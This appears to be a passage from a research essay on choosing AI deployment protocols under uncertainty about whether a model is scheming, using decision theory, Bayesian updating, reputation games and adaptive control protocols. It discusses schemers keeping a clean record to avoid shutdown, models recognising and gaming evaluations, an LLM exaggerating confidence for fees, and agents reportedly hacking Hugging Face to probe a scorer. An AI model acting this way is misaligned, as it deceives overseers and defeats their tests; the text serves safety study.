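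Hurwicz also looked for conditions under which only the best and worst cases should matter. One is that it makes no difference which possibility brings which payoff. Another is that dividing a possibility in two makes no difference if each option being compared pays the same in both halves. Together with consistent preferences and a weak requirement to favour better payoffs, these conditions imply that a person should be indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst payoffs. Suppose one option pays 0, 0 and 1 across three possibilities, while another pays 0, 1 and 1. The second is never worse and sometimes better, yet the conditions make them equal. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that the conditions contradict each other if we also require a person to prefer options like the second.

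Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online 2011), present this kind of result as a characterization of complete ignorance, but a developer isn't completely ignorant. The condition that possibilities are interchangeable would make B, which is worth 0.80 with a benign model and −5 with a schemer, equivalent to a protocol worth −5 with a benign model and 0.80 with a schemer. Anyone who thinks the model is more likely to be benign should prefer B, so a developer with evidence for that view is already using a belief about *p* to choose.

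Hurwicz's rule also depends on how the developer describes the worst case. The score above averages over whether an attack succeeds, so it uses a probability, *h*. If the worst case is instead the harm itself, A, B and C all have the same worst payoff of −100. A then scores higher than B and C because it is more useful, and the developer chooses A if *k* is below about 0.9 per cent and D if it is above. Under this rule, the developer can choose intermediate protection only if they trust *h* enough to use it as a probability.

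In Fudenberg and Liang's treatment model, the weight α on the worst case can represent either belief or pessimism. In an appendix to the September 2025 version, they separate suspicion of the AI from pessimism about the facts, for groups in which fewer than a third of patients need treatment. They keep α for the AI and, following Hurwicz, put a weight of β on the facts being as unfavourable as possible. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment, full reliance on the AI is worth 0.3(1 − β) when the AI is aligned and −0.3β when it isn't. The weighted payoff is 0.3(1 − α − β), so the designer should use the AI when α + β < 1. With β = 0.2, the designer would stop using it at α = 0.8. Fudenberg and Liang also call β a probability, but it is easier to understand as pessimism because the facts have no motives.

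### Should the developer assume the worst?

One reason to plan as though the model were scheming is that developers may be unable to justify any estimate of *p*. Balesni and colleagues find little agreement on how to make a strong argument that a model is aligned, or on whether anyone can. If nobody can, a developer who multiplies the harm by a small *p* may approve a dangerous protocol for no good reason. A cap on *h* doesn't require an estimate of *p*. The developer tests whether the protocol would withstand a schemer, and an outsider can check the result without sharing the developer's opinion of the model.

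Someone who prefers weighting will ask how the cap was chosen. In the running example, a cap of 0.01 leads to C, which is the best protocol only if *p* is between 7 and 33 per cent. A developer who adopts the cap and says that *p* is about 1 per cent is acting as if the loss were at least 740 times the full value of the work, even though they have put it at 100 times. Adopting any cap above zero means accepting some chance of harm from a schemer, which can be justified only if scheming is unlikely or the work is worth the risk. Moving from B to C to meet the cap also gives up 0.30 of the attainable value if the model is benign, which is $3 million if full use is worth $10 million.

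Defenders of the cap can reply that one mistake is worse than the other. Choosing A when *p* is 0.1 loses 2.495, compared with only 0.421 for choosing C when *p* is 0.001. A developer who is too cautious may be able to relax the checks later, as better evidence arrives, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. Defenders can also argue that a developer who is keen to use the model can easily persuade themselves that *p* is low, and that a limit fixed in advance is harder to argue away.

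The expected-value calculation already includes the first part of this reply. When 0.001 and 0.1 are equally plausible, the average rules out A because of the large loss at 0.1, but B is still better than C. *L* should include the permanence of the harm. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive, and someone who thinks alignment arguments are immature may have to wait a long time. But the point about self-deception is still valid, because the calculation can't correct for wishful thinking about *p*.

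The cap depends on evidence too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *h* is at most 0.01, a developer needs about 300 independent trial attacks with no serious harm. Those trials support the cap only if the testers are better than the model at defeating the safeguards, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate this. They think the testers may be better for now, partly because testers can learn from a failed attempt while a model would probably be caught. They also assume that the safeguards won't weaken over time, for instance because human reviewers grow less vigilant, and that nobody steals the model and runs it without the safeguards. As models improve, a value for *h* may become as hard to justify as a value for *p*.

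The Hodges and Lehmann rule lets a developer act on both arguments. They choose by expected value among the protocols that the cap allows, and set the cap to guard against a prior that is too low. In the running example, a cap of 0.05 does this while giving up little expected value. The developer would need a further reason to set the cap at 0.01, such as a larger loss than they have assumed.

### When the loss is uncertain

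The developer may know even less about *L* than about *p*. Suppose *p* is fixed at 0.01 but *L* could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

| Protocol | Value at *L* = 10 | Value at *L* = 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.911 | −2.060 | 2.455 |
| B | 0.787 | 0.292 | 0.124 |
| C | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.417 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.911 |

Maximising the worst expected value again selects C, and minimising the largest regret again selects B. If *p* also ranges from 0.001 to 0.1, both rules select a more cautious option. The worst combination is *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 1,000, where C is worth −0.55 and B is worth −4.28, so the worst-value rule selects D. The largest regret is now 0.55 for C, 0.946 for D and 4.28 for B, so the regret rule selects C.

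A developer who can assign probabilities to different losses needs only the average loss, but a remote possibility can dominate the average. If *L* is 10 with probability 0.99 and 1 million with probability 0.01, the average is about 10,000. At *p* = 0.01, the formula then selects D, although there is a 99% chance that A is the best choice. If the loss is infinite, A, B and C all have an expected value of minus infinity at any *p* above zero, so the formula can't rank C above A, even though A is 30 times more likely to let a schemer cause the harm.

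*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) includes a proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero, as one response to infinite and unbounded values. This would stop remote catastrophes from dominating the decision, but the result depends on how the developer divides up the risk. For example, a deployment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe can be divided into 10,000 shorter periods with a chance of about 1 in 10 million each. A developer who ignored any chance below 1 in a million could approve every period separately and so accept a total risk that they would have refused.

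Very large losses can also count in favour of using a model. At *p* = 0.01, protocol C has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a schemer cause a catastrophe. If the model's work would reduce the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from some other source by 2 in 10,000, using it lowers the total risk however large *L* is. The developer still has to show that the reduction is real, which may be harder than estimating *h*. Anyone who wants to deploy the model also has a motive to exaggerate the reduction.

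### Whose loss counts

A company can't lose more than it is worth, but the harm to other people has no such limit. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the developer 50 times the full value of the work and cost society 1,000 times that value. At *p* = 0.01, the developer chooses A because its expected value to them is 0.791, compared with 0.767 for B. For society, A is worth −2.06 and C is worth 0.395. Choosing A therefore gains the company about 0.02 over B but leaves society about 2.45 worse off than C would.

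Society may also gain more from the work than the developer does, since customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. If the total benefit is five times the developer's share, the loss is 200 times that benefit instead of 1,000. Protocol B is then best for society, and it is still more cautious than the developer's choice.

The same incentives can distort the harm probability, *h*. Balesni and colleagues note that finding flaws in the safeguards can delay a release, so testers who want a quick release have a reason to be less thorough. They suggest paying testers partly for the flaws they find, using testers without shares in the company, and bringing in government institutes or other outside experts. Understating *h* shrinks the harm term in the formula, as understating *L* does, and the two errors multiply. If a developer counts one twentieth of the loss and measures one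 third of the true *h*, the harm term is 60 times too small.

A regulator could deal with the difference in *L* by setting the cap on *h* according to society's loss. With a cap of 0.01, the developer in this example would choose C, even if they counted only their own loss of 50. They would still have a reason to report a low *h*, so the regulator would also need test results from someone who doesn't profit from the release.

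## Updating the prior from observed behaviour

Once the model is in use, the developer can watch what it does and revise *p*. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the model is scheming, divided by its probability if the model is benign. If a schemer is five times as likely as a benign model to do something, seeing it multiplies the odds of scheming by five. If both are equally likely to do it, the odds stay the same, even if the behaviour looks alarming or reassuring.

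### Alarms and clean periods

Suppose *p* is 0.01 (odds of 0.0101), and the developer has a check that raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of work periods when the model is benign. How the result should change this estimate depends on how often a schemer would trigger the alarm.

| Periods in which a schemer triggers an alarm | Likelihood ratio of one alarm | *p* after one alarm | Likelihood ratio of one clean period | Clean periods until the odds fall below 0.006 |
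|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 67% | 0.801 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 9% | 0.991 | 58 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1% | 1 | never |

The last column uses odds of 0.006 because the running example switches between protocols A and B at that value. If a schemer triggers an alarm in 20 per cent of periods, it has a clean period 80 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent for a benign model. Each clean period multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.999, and three of them bring the odds down to 0.0052. If a schemer triggers alarms exactly as often as a benign model, neither an alarm nor a clean period changes the odds.

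A clean record is evidence against scheming only to the extent that a schemer would have failed to keep one. Three clean periods that half of all schemers would have failed reduce the probability of scheming more than a thousand that every schemer would have passed.

It also takes many clean periods to cancel the effect of one alarm, 24 in the top row of the table and 255 in the middle row. On average, though, watching the model leaves *p* unchanged. In the top row, the chance of an alarm in the next period is about 0.3 per cent. An alarm would raise *p* to 67 per cent, and a clean period would lower it to 0.80 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is exactly the 1 per cent the developer started with. A developer who is sure in advance that the evidence will lower *p* should already be using the lower figure.

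The alarm rate for benign models matters as much as the rate for schemers. If a benign model triggers the alarm in 1 per cent of periods instead of 0.1 per cent, the likelihood ratio in the top row falls from 200 to 20, and one alarm raises *p* to 17 per cent instead of 67 per cent. Multiplying the ratios for several periods is valid only if, for a given type of model, the results in different periods are independent. If the same fault in the check causes two alarms, the second adds no evidence of scheming.

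In practice the developer won't know which row of the table applies. If they think a third of possible schemers belong in each row, the odds fall below 0.006 after 28 clean periods. They can never fall below 0.0034, because the schemers in the bottom row trigger no more alarms than a benign model. If the developer puts more than about 59 per cent of possible schemers in that row, the odds never fall to 0.006. With equal thirds, the bottom row accounts for 63 per cent of the remaining probability of scheming after 58 clean periods. A long clean record is therefore evidence against scheming, but a model that is scheming despite such a record is probably good at avoiding alarms.

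Evidence can be slow to settle the disagreement over priors. A developer whose *p* ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 has odds between 0.001 and 0.111. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies both odds by 10, so *p* then ranges from about 0.01 to 0.53. The higher odds remain 111 times the lower ones as long as the developer uses the same likelihood ratios at both ends. The two probabilities come close together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both near zero or both near one.

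### Rates of behaviour

A developer can measure how often a model misbehaves without asking why it does. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, run the same prompts repeatedly and use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of a given behaviour on each prompt. By Laplace's rule of succession, a behaviour that never appears in 1,000 runs of a prompt has an estimated rate of 1 in 1,002. For the next run, their method picks the prompt where another result would reduce uncertainty most. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, one version of the method needed 43 to 44 per cent fewer runs on average than spreading runs evenly across prompts.

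Bayesian updating on 1,000 clean runs can make a developer confident that the model's rate of misbehaviour is low, but *p* is the probability that the model is scheming. A benign model and a schemer that behaves well during the test would both produce 1,000 clean runs, so the results don't help the developer tell which model they have.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast behaviour too rare to show up in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model will produce the bad output, even if it never does. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

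The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues recognise that a difference between them can cause failures a test would miss. A schemer could cause such failures by behaving differently when it detects a test. Rates measured this way are therefore better evidence about *a*, the chance of a serious accident with a benign model, than about *p*.

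### Why a schemer keeps its record clean

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s: why a large firm would fight small competitors at a loss. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from Reinhard Selten's example of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the store either gives way, for a payoff of 0, or fights, for a payoff of −1. The store does best when the competitor stays out, which gives it a payoff of more than 1.

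Selten pointed out that the store has no reason to fight the last competitor, since no later ones are left to frighten off. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened before, so the store has no reason to fight the one before it either. The same argument applies to each earlier competitor, so every competitor enters and the store always gives way, even though it seems that the store should fight early competitors to frighten off later ones.

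Kreps and Wilson suppose there is a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it enjoys fighting. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs above. A weak store now gains by acting like a strong one, and it keeps this up until near the end. In their example, the chance of a strong store is 0.1, and a competitor enters if it thinks the store is more likely than not to give way. With 100 competitors in a row, the first 97 stay out. Even if the chance were only 1 in 1,000, the first 91 would stay out.

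If one of the early competitors did enter, both kinds of store would fight, so observers would still put the chance that the store is strong at 0.1. Fighting is evidence of strength only when a weak store might give way. When the 98th competitor enters, a weak store fights with probability 1/3. If the store fights, the chance that it is strong rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25. If it gives way, everyone knows from then on that it is weak.

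In a companion article, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) study the same effect in more detailed models of firms. There too, a firm can accept losses against early rivals because its reputation deters later ones.

A schemer that wants to stay in use is like the weak store, and the type it imitates is the benign model. Suppose that a small misdeed is worth 1 to the schemer and has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, in which case the developer stops using it. If continued use is worth 50 to the schemer, the misdeed carries an expected loss of 10, so the schemer behaves well. It would take the risk only if continued use were worth less than 5. As long as continued use is worth more than that, the schemer's good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the developer's *p*.

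A real schemer may be worse at keeping up a false reputation than the weak store in Kreps and Wilson's game. Their players reason perfectly, whereas a model may misjudge the chance of discovery or fail to act consistently, in which case clean periods are some evidence against scheming. On the other hand, every competitor sees exactly what the store did, while a developer sees only the misconduct that the checks catch. The store also knows which competitor is last, whereas few deployments have a known final day. Still, a schemer that expects the developer to replace it soon would have less reason to protect its record.

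### A test the AI can't tell from real use

The developer could design tests in which a schemer must give up something it wants in order to behave well. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models how this might work. A principal, representing the developer, decides whether to deploy an AI that is either aligned or misaligned, and *p* is her prior probability that it is misaligned. A deployed AI takes either a good or a bad action.

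| Outcome | Principal's payoff | Aligned AI's payoff | Misaligned AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, good action | *G* | *G* | −1 |
| Deployed, bad action | −1 | −1 | *R* |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*G* is the benefit of the good action relative to the harm of the bad one, and *R* is what a misaligned AI gains from the bad action. The principal can't punish the AI or limit what it does once deployed. She can only test it beforehand on a simulated version of the task. If the AI knows when it is in a test, aligned and misaligned AIs both take the good action there, so the test can't distinguish them.

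Chen and colleagues therefore suppose the principal can hide from the AI which episode is real. She might run many copies with identical memories, in tests that look exactly like the real task. The AI can't behave differently in the real episode, so it has to choose a single probability *x* of taking the good action for every episode.

Suppose she deploys the AI only if it takes the good action in all *N* tests. A misaligned AI that always takes the bad action is never deployed. If it always takes the good action, it gets deployed but does only what it dislikes, for a payoff of −1. Its expected payoff is *x*ᴺ[(1 − *x*)*R* − *x*], which is highest when

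*x* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)].

This is always less than 1, so the AI sometimes takes the bad action in a test. Its chance of passing all the tests is *x*ᴺ:

| Number of tests | Chance of passing if *R* = 1 | Chance of passing if *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | negligible | 0.2% |

An aligned AI always passes, so these figures are also the likelihood ratios of a clean result. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect, and they prove that the principal can make it as strong as she likes by adding enough tests. An AI with more to gain from the bad action imitates an aligned one more often, so the principal needs more tests to catch it.

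They also find a disciplining effect. A misaligned AI that passes still takes the good action some of the time after deployment, because it doesn't know the episode is real. It won't do so with a probability above *R*/(*R* + 1), since it would then rather not be deployed. The principal gains from deploying it only if that probability is above 1/(*G* + 1). With *R* = 9 and *G* = 1, she needs a probability above 50 per cent, and can get almost 90 per cent by running many tests and promising to deploy the AI if slightly under 90 per cent of its actions are good. At *p* = 0.5, this policy is worth nearly 0.9 to her, compared with 0.5 for deploying only aligned AIs.

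Discipline is much less useful when the possible harm is great. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, *G* is 0.01 and the principal needs the AI to take the good action more than 99 per cent of the time. A misaligned AI would accept that only if *R* were above 100. Otherwise, the principal's best option is to screen it out.

The principal also needs to be able to keep her promise. If she would gain by deploying even a misaligned AI that behaves well 90 per cent of the time, she has no reason to reject it over any test result. An AI that expects her to deploy it regardless has no reason to behave well. Without a binding promise, she can therefore do no better than if she deployed only aligned AIs. Screening still works without a binding promise, because under screening it is in her own interest to refuse an AI that has taken the bad action.

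Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works in the long run even if the AI gets clues about whether it is in a test or in real use, as long as every clue it might see in real use also appears in some tests. But clues can make screening very slow. Suppose *R* = 1 and the AI sees a certain clue in all real use and in one test in 100. It can behave perfectly in the other 99 tests, and after the clue it takes the good action at most half the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is then at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, and it can take up to 460 tests to reduce the odds tenfold, compared with four if the AI had no clues.

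If the AI remembers its earlier episodes, the principal can still keep it uncertain about whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose she picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploys the AI after that many tests if all its actions so far were good. A misaligned AI does best by taking the bad action straight away, because waiting only reduces its payoff. This first episode has a 99 per cent chance of being a test, in which case she catches the AI.

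The plan fails if she can't commit to it. One time in 100, the random number requires her to deploy an untested AI, although she knows a misaligned one would take the bad action immediately. If she thinks misalignment is likely enough, she will refuse. Choosing a different plan doesn't help. In the last episode she might allow, the AI knows it is no longer in a test, so a misaligned one takes the bad action for certain. She will allow that episode only if she already thinks misalignment is unlikely. Chen and colleagues show that, in any equilibrium of this kind, good behaviour in the tests never lowers her probability of misalignment below her prior. She gets the larger of 0 and (1 − *p*)*G* − *p*, the same as if she had decided without testing.

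These results apply to tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly and whose results she can judge correctly. She may be unable to do either for long or complicated work. Chen and colleagues also leave out what happens after a failed test. If a misaligned AI expects the principal to replace it with another that has similar goals, it has less to lose from being caught. They also assume that the misaligned AI would rather not be used than do good work, which makes it unusually hostile in one respect. If it had the opposite preference, the principal could get it to behave well every time, though she still wouldn't know which type she has.

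### When the evidence is the model's own word

Chen and colleagues' principal has only one doubt about the AI, but a developer often can't tell whether a model is misleading them or is not very good at the task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who is unsure about both an AI agent's honesty and its ability. For each task, the agent reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports what it believes, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user then either pays a fee to hand over the task or does it herself at greater cost. She finds out whether the agent could do the task only if she hands it over.

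A single report can raise the probability that an agent is honest while lowering the probability that it is able. Suppose that half of agents are honest and half are able, independently of each other. Able agents find 80 per cent of tasks easy, and the others find 40 per cent easy. Honest agents report low confidence on hard tasks, while strategic agents always report high confidence. A report of low confidence must then come from an honest agent, so the probability that the agent is honest rises from 50 to 100 per cent. The probability that it is able falls from 50 to 25 per cent, because less able agents find tasks hard three times as often.

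Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium in either period of their two-period game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would take a high report to mean an easy task and put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent facing a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no reputation for honesty when it failed. If the user hands over only tasks reported with high confidence, an agent whose reputation is good enough to survive a failure exaggerates on every hard task.

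A language model also played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. A report of high confidence therefore multiplies the odds that a task is one the model would probably complete by only about 1.8 (0.983/0.560). Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always exaggerate, the model did so 72 per cent of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hand over the task.

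Arghal and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 in it. The average difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers also fell from 0.285 to 0.139 in the game, so the model's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

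The strategic agent in this game wants revenue and has no plan to cause serious harm, so it is not a schemer in the sense used here. A company might even have trained it, deliberately or not, to win more business. Exaggerated confidence is therefore weak evidence of scheming. But the game helps a developer interpret what a model says about itself. If a schemer and a benign model would both deny having hidden goals, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a developer who takes it at face value lets a schemer lie without consequence.

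### Models that recognise tests

Chen and colleagues' tests work only if a schemer can't reliably recognise them, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and work sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Google's scores, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

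These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks, not whether it thinks about the question unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice spontaneously, but this assumes the model answers honestly, and a schemer could pretend not to recognise tests. A set of questions chosen for one model can also understate another's ability by up to 0.08, which is larger than some of the differences between models.

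Models also mention tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a 2026 study of six models, found that simple statistical classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones moderately well using each model's internal activity.

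A model's ability to recognise tests matters for *p* only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that their training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent across their tests. They also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being tested, and could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

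Other results on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a high recognition score is changing its behaviour, although a schemer would have a reason to do so.

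Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of schemers that don't recognise it, while benign models and schemers that do recognise it always pass. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then as follows.

| Chance that a schemer recognises a test | One clean test | Ten clean tests, recognised independently | Ten clean tests, all recognised or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
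| 80% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

If a schemer has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising each test, ten clean results cut the odds of scheming by a factor of about eight. If the tests share a feature that gives them all away, ten clean results lower *p* hardly more than one would. Average recognition scores can also mislead, because a schemer doesn't need to classify every case correctly. It could behave well whenever it has any doubt and misbehave only when it is nearly certain that the situation is real. The developer therefore needs at least some tests that look as real as the most convincing real use, as in Chen and colleagues' condition about clues.

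Benign models recognise tests too, so recognising one is not itself a sign of scheming. It can also make a failed test less informative. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. Suppose a schemer fails a test 20 per cent of the time. If a benign model fails 0.1 per cent of the time, one failure multiplies the odds of scheming by 200. If benign models fail 5 per cent of the time because they don't take the simulation seriously, one failure multiplies the odds by only 4.

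An outside evaluator once declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the evaluator considered the test results unreliable because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. For a developer who agrees, the likelihood ratio of those results is close to 1, so *p* should stay where it was before the tests.

### Clear misconduct with an unclear motive

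In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was serious misconduct, but how far it should raise *p* depends on why the agents did it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That suggests a model that cares only about its score on the current task, which Carlsmith distinguishes from a schemer.

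The conclusion is tentative. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. The written reasoning of the agents under investigation is also weaker evidence of motive if a schemer might write it to mislead.

An example with invented figures shows how such a finding might affect *p*. Before the incident, the developer thinks the model has a 1 per cent chance of being a schemer with long-term goals, a 30 per cent chance of being a score-seeker that will break rules to do well on its task, and a 69 per cent chance of being an ordinary model. A schemer or a score-seeker has a 10 per cent chance of misconduct like this, and an ordinary model has a 0.1 per cent chance. The misconduct then raises the probability of a schemer from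 1 to about 3.2 per cent. A schemer is 100 times as likely as an ordinary model to behave this way, but the likelihood ratio between schemers and all non-schemers is only 3.2, because so many non-schemers are score-seekers.

Now suppose investigators conclude that the model was motivated by the score. They would conclude this 90 per cent of the time if the model were a score-seeker or an ordinary model, and 30 per cent of the time if it were a schemer. The probability that the model is a schemer falls back to about 1.1 per cent, close to where it began, and the probability that it is a score-seeker is now about 97 per cent.

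The developer still has good reason to change how they use the model. Suppose that under protocol B a score-seeker has a 0.002 chance of causing a serious accident and an ordinary model has a 0.0001 chance. With *L* at 100, the incident raises the expected loss from accidents from about 0.07 to about 0.19. The expected loss from scheming is still only about 0.05.

This calculation counts score-seekers as benign, although a score-seeker that covertly carries out a long plan would meet the wider definition of scheming. A developer who counts those models as schemers would set *p* much higher after the incident. The developer would then need a separate harm probability for them, because a score-seeker causes serious harm only when that helps its score.

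## Moving between safer and more useful protocols

A developer who updates *p* during a deployment can also change protocol during it. The rules then have two levels. A micro-protocol governs a single task or period of work, and a macro-protocol determines which micro-protocol to use next, based on what the developer has observed so far. Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed and tested such a design in *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*.

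### Choosing one period at a time

The simplest macro-protocol repeats the expected-value calculation. The developer starts with a prior probability *p* that the model is scheming, uses the micro-protocol that is best for that *p*, records what happens, updates *p* and chooses again.

In the running example, A, B, C and D are now micro-protocols, and their scores apply to one period. The loss has to be on the same scale, so *L* = 100 means 100 times the value of one period's full use. The length of a period has little effect on the probabilities at which the choice switches. If the developer divides each period into 50 shorter ones, the same harm is 50 times larger relative to one period's work, but it is about 50 times less likely in any one period, so the product *Lh* hardly changes.

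The developer starts at *p* = 0.01 with protocol B. What they do next depends on what they observe.

| Observation under B | Likelihood ratio | New *p* | Next protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 clean periods, each with a ratio of 0.991 | 0.59 | just under 0.6% | A |
| One alarm from a weak check | 10 | 9% | C |
| One alarm from a strong check | 200 | 67% | D |

If the alarm with a ratio of 10 was false, the developer can recover from it. If the check works equally well under C, the odds fall below 0.075 after 33 clean periods and the developer returns to B. A benign model does 0.30 less work in each of those periods, which adds up to about ten periods of full work. If a benign model triggers an alarm once in 1,000 periods, the loss is about 1 per cent.

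The alarm with a ratio of 200 is harder to recover from. The developer stops using the model, so there are no more clean periods to lower the probability of scheming. It stays at 67 per cent, and the rule keeps the model off for good, even though there is a one in three chance that the model is benign. To change this, the developer has to find evidence outside the model's work, for example by investigating what caused the alarm.

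### What evidence is worth

Suppose the developer could learn for certain whether the model is scheming before choosing a protocol. They would use A if the model is benign and D if it is scheming, so at *p* = 0.01 they could expect 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9405. Without the information, they would choose B and expect 0.742. The information is worth the difference, 0.1985, or about a fifth of a period's full work.

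The same calculation gives 0.03 at *p* = 0.001 and 0.505 at *p* = 0.1. At 67 per cent, after the strong alarm, it gives 0.31. A reliable investigation that uses up the equivalent of one period's full work would therefore make up that loss within four periods, even though the model is probably scheming.

Real evidence is weaker than certainty and adds less value. A schemer triggers the strong check in 20 per cent of periods. If the developer can watch one harmless trial period before choosing, they will use D after an alarm and B otherwise. This raises the expected value only from 0.742 to 0.751, because one clean period isn't enough to justify A. After three clean trial periods A becomes the best choice, and having three trials raises the expected value by 0.042. Ten trials raise it by 0.159, about four fifths of the gain from certainty. These figures assume that a schemer behaves in the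 trial as it would in real work.

A developer can compare such figures with the computing power that checking requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If computing power accounted for a tenth of the value of the work, monitoring would reduce that value by 0.02 per period. One trial period raises the expected value of each later period by only 0.009, but the developer can use the result in every later period, so the total gain exceeds 0.02 after three of them.

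### What the one-period rule misses

Choosing the best protocol for each period separately gives the best total only if the choice doesn't affect later periods. It usually does, because protocols differ in how much they reveal.

Suppose that *p* = 0.1 and two periods of work remain. As in the earlier example of caught attacks, B catches 90 per cent of schemers in a period and C catches 40 per cent. Neither ever accuses a benign model, and a harm in one period doesn't change the value of the next. Under the one-period rule, the developer starts with C, which is worth 0.35 against 0.22 for B, and switches to B if C catches nothing. The second period is worth 0.42 on average, counting cases where C caught a schemer as zero, so the total is 0.77. If the developer starts with B instead, a period without a catch is much stronger evidence that the model is benign. The second period is then worth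 0.67, for a total of 0.89.

So the developer should start with B, although C is better for the first period alone. With two periods left, the point at which they should start with C rises from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent. But getting the extra information is more dangerous, because B has a 0.5 per cent chance of serious harm in the first period, compared with 0.1 per cent for C. A developer who could learn as much from a simulation, where an attack harms nobody, would have no reason to take that risk.

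Some choices also can't be reversed. Suppose *p* is 0.005, ten periods remain, and the developer will learn for certain at the end of the first whether the model is scheming. For one period, A is slightly better than B, at 0.795 against 0.771. But if A gives the model access that the developer can never withdraw, choosing A now means using it for all ten periods, which is worth 7.95 in total. Starting with B and moving to A only if the model turns out to be benign is worth 9.28. If the developer could withdraw the access, starting with A would be worth 9.30, so starting with A is worse only because the access is permanent.

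*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the same idea to single tasks. It calls for stricter limits on tasks with lasting effects, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than on tasks such as drafting the email. It also argues that oversight should vary with the task and that, when conditions are uncertain, people should step in as problems arise instead of only at checkpoints fixed in advance. A macro-protocol can adjust limits and oversight to the task by giving each kind of task its own *L* and *h* while using the same *p* for all.

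### Sequential tests and belief states

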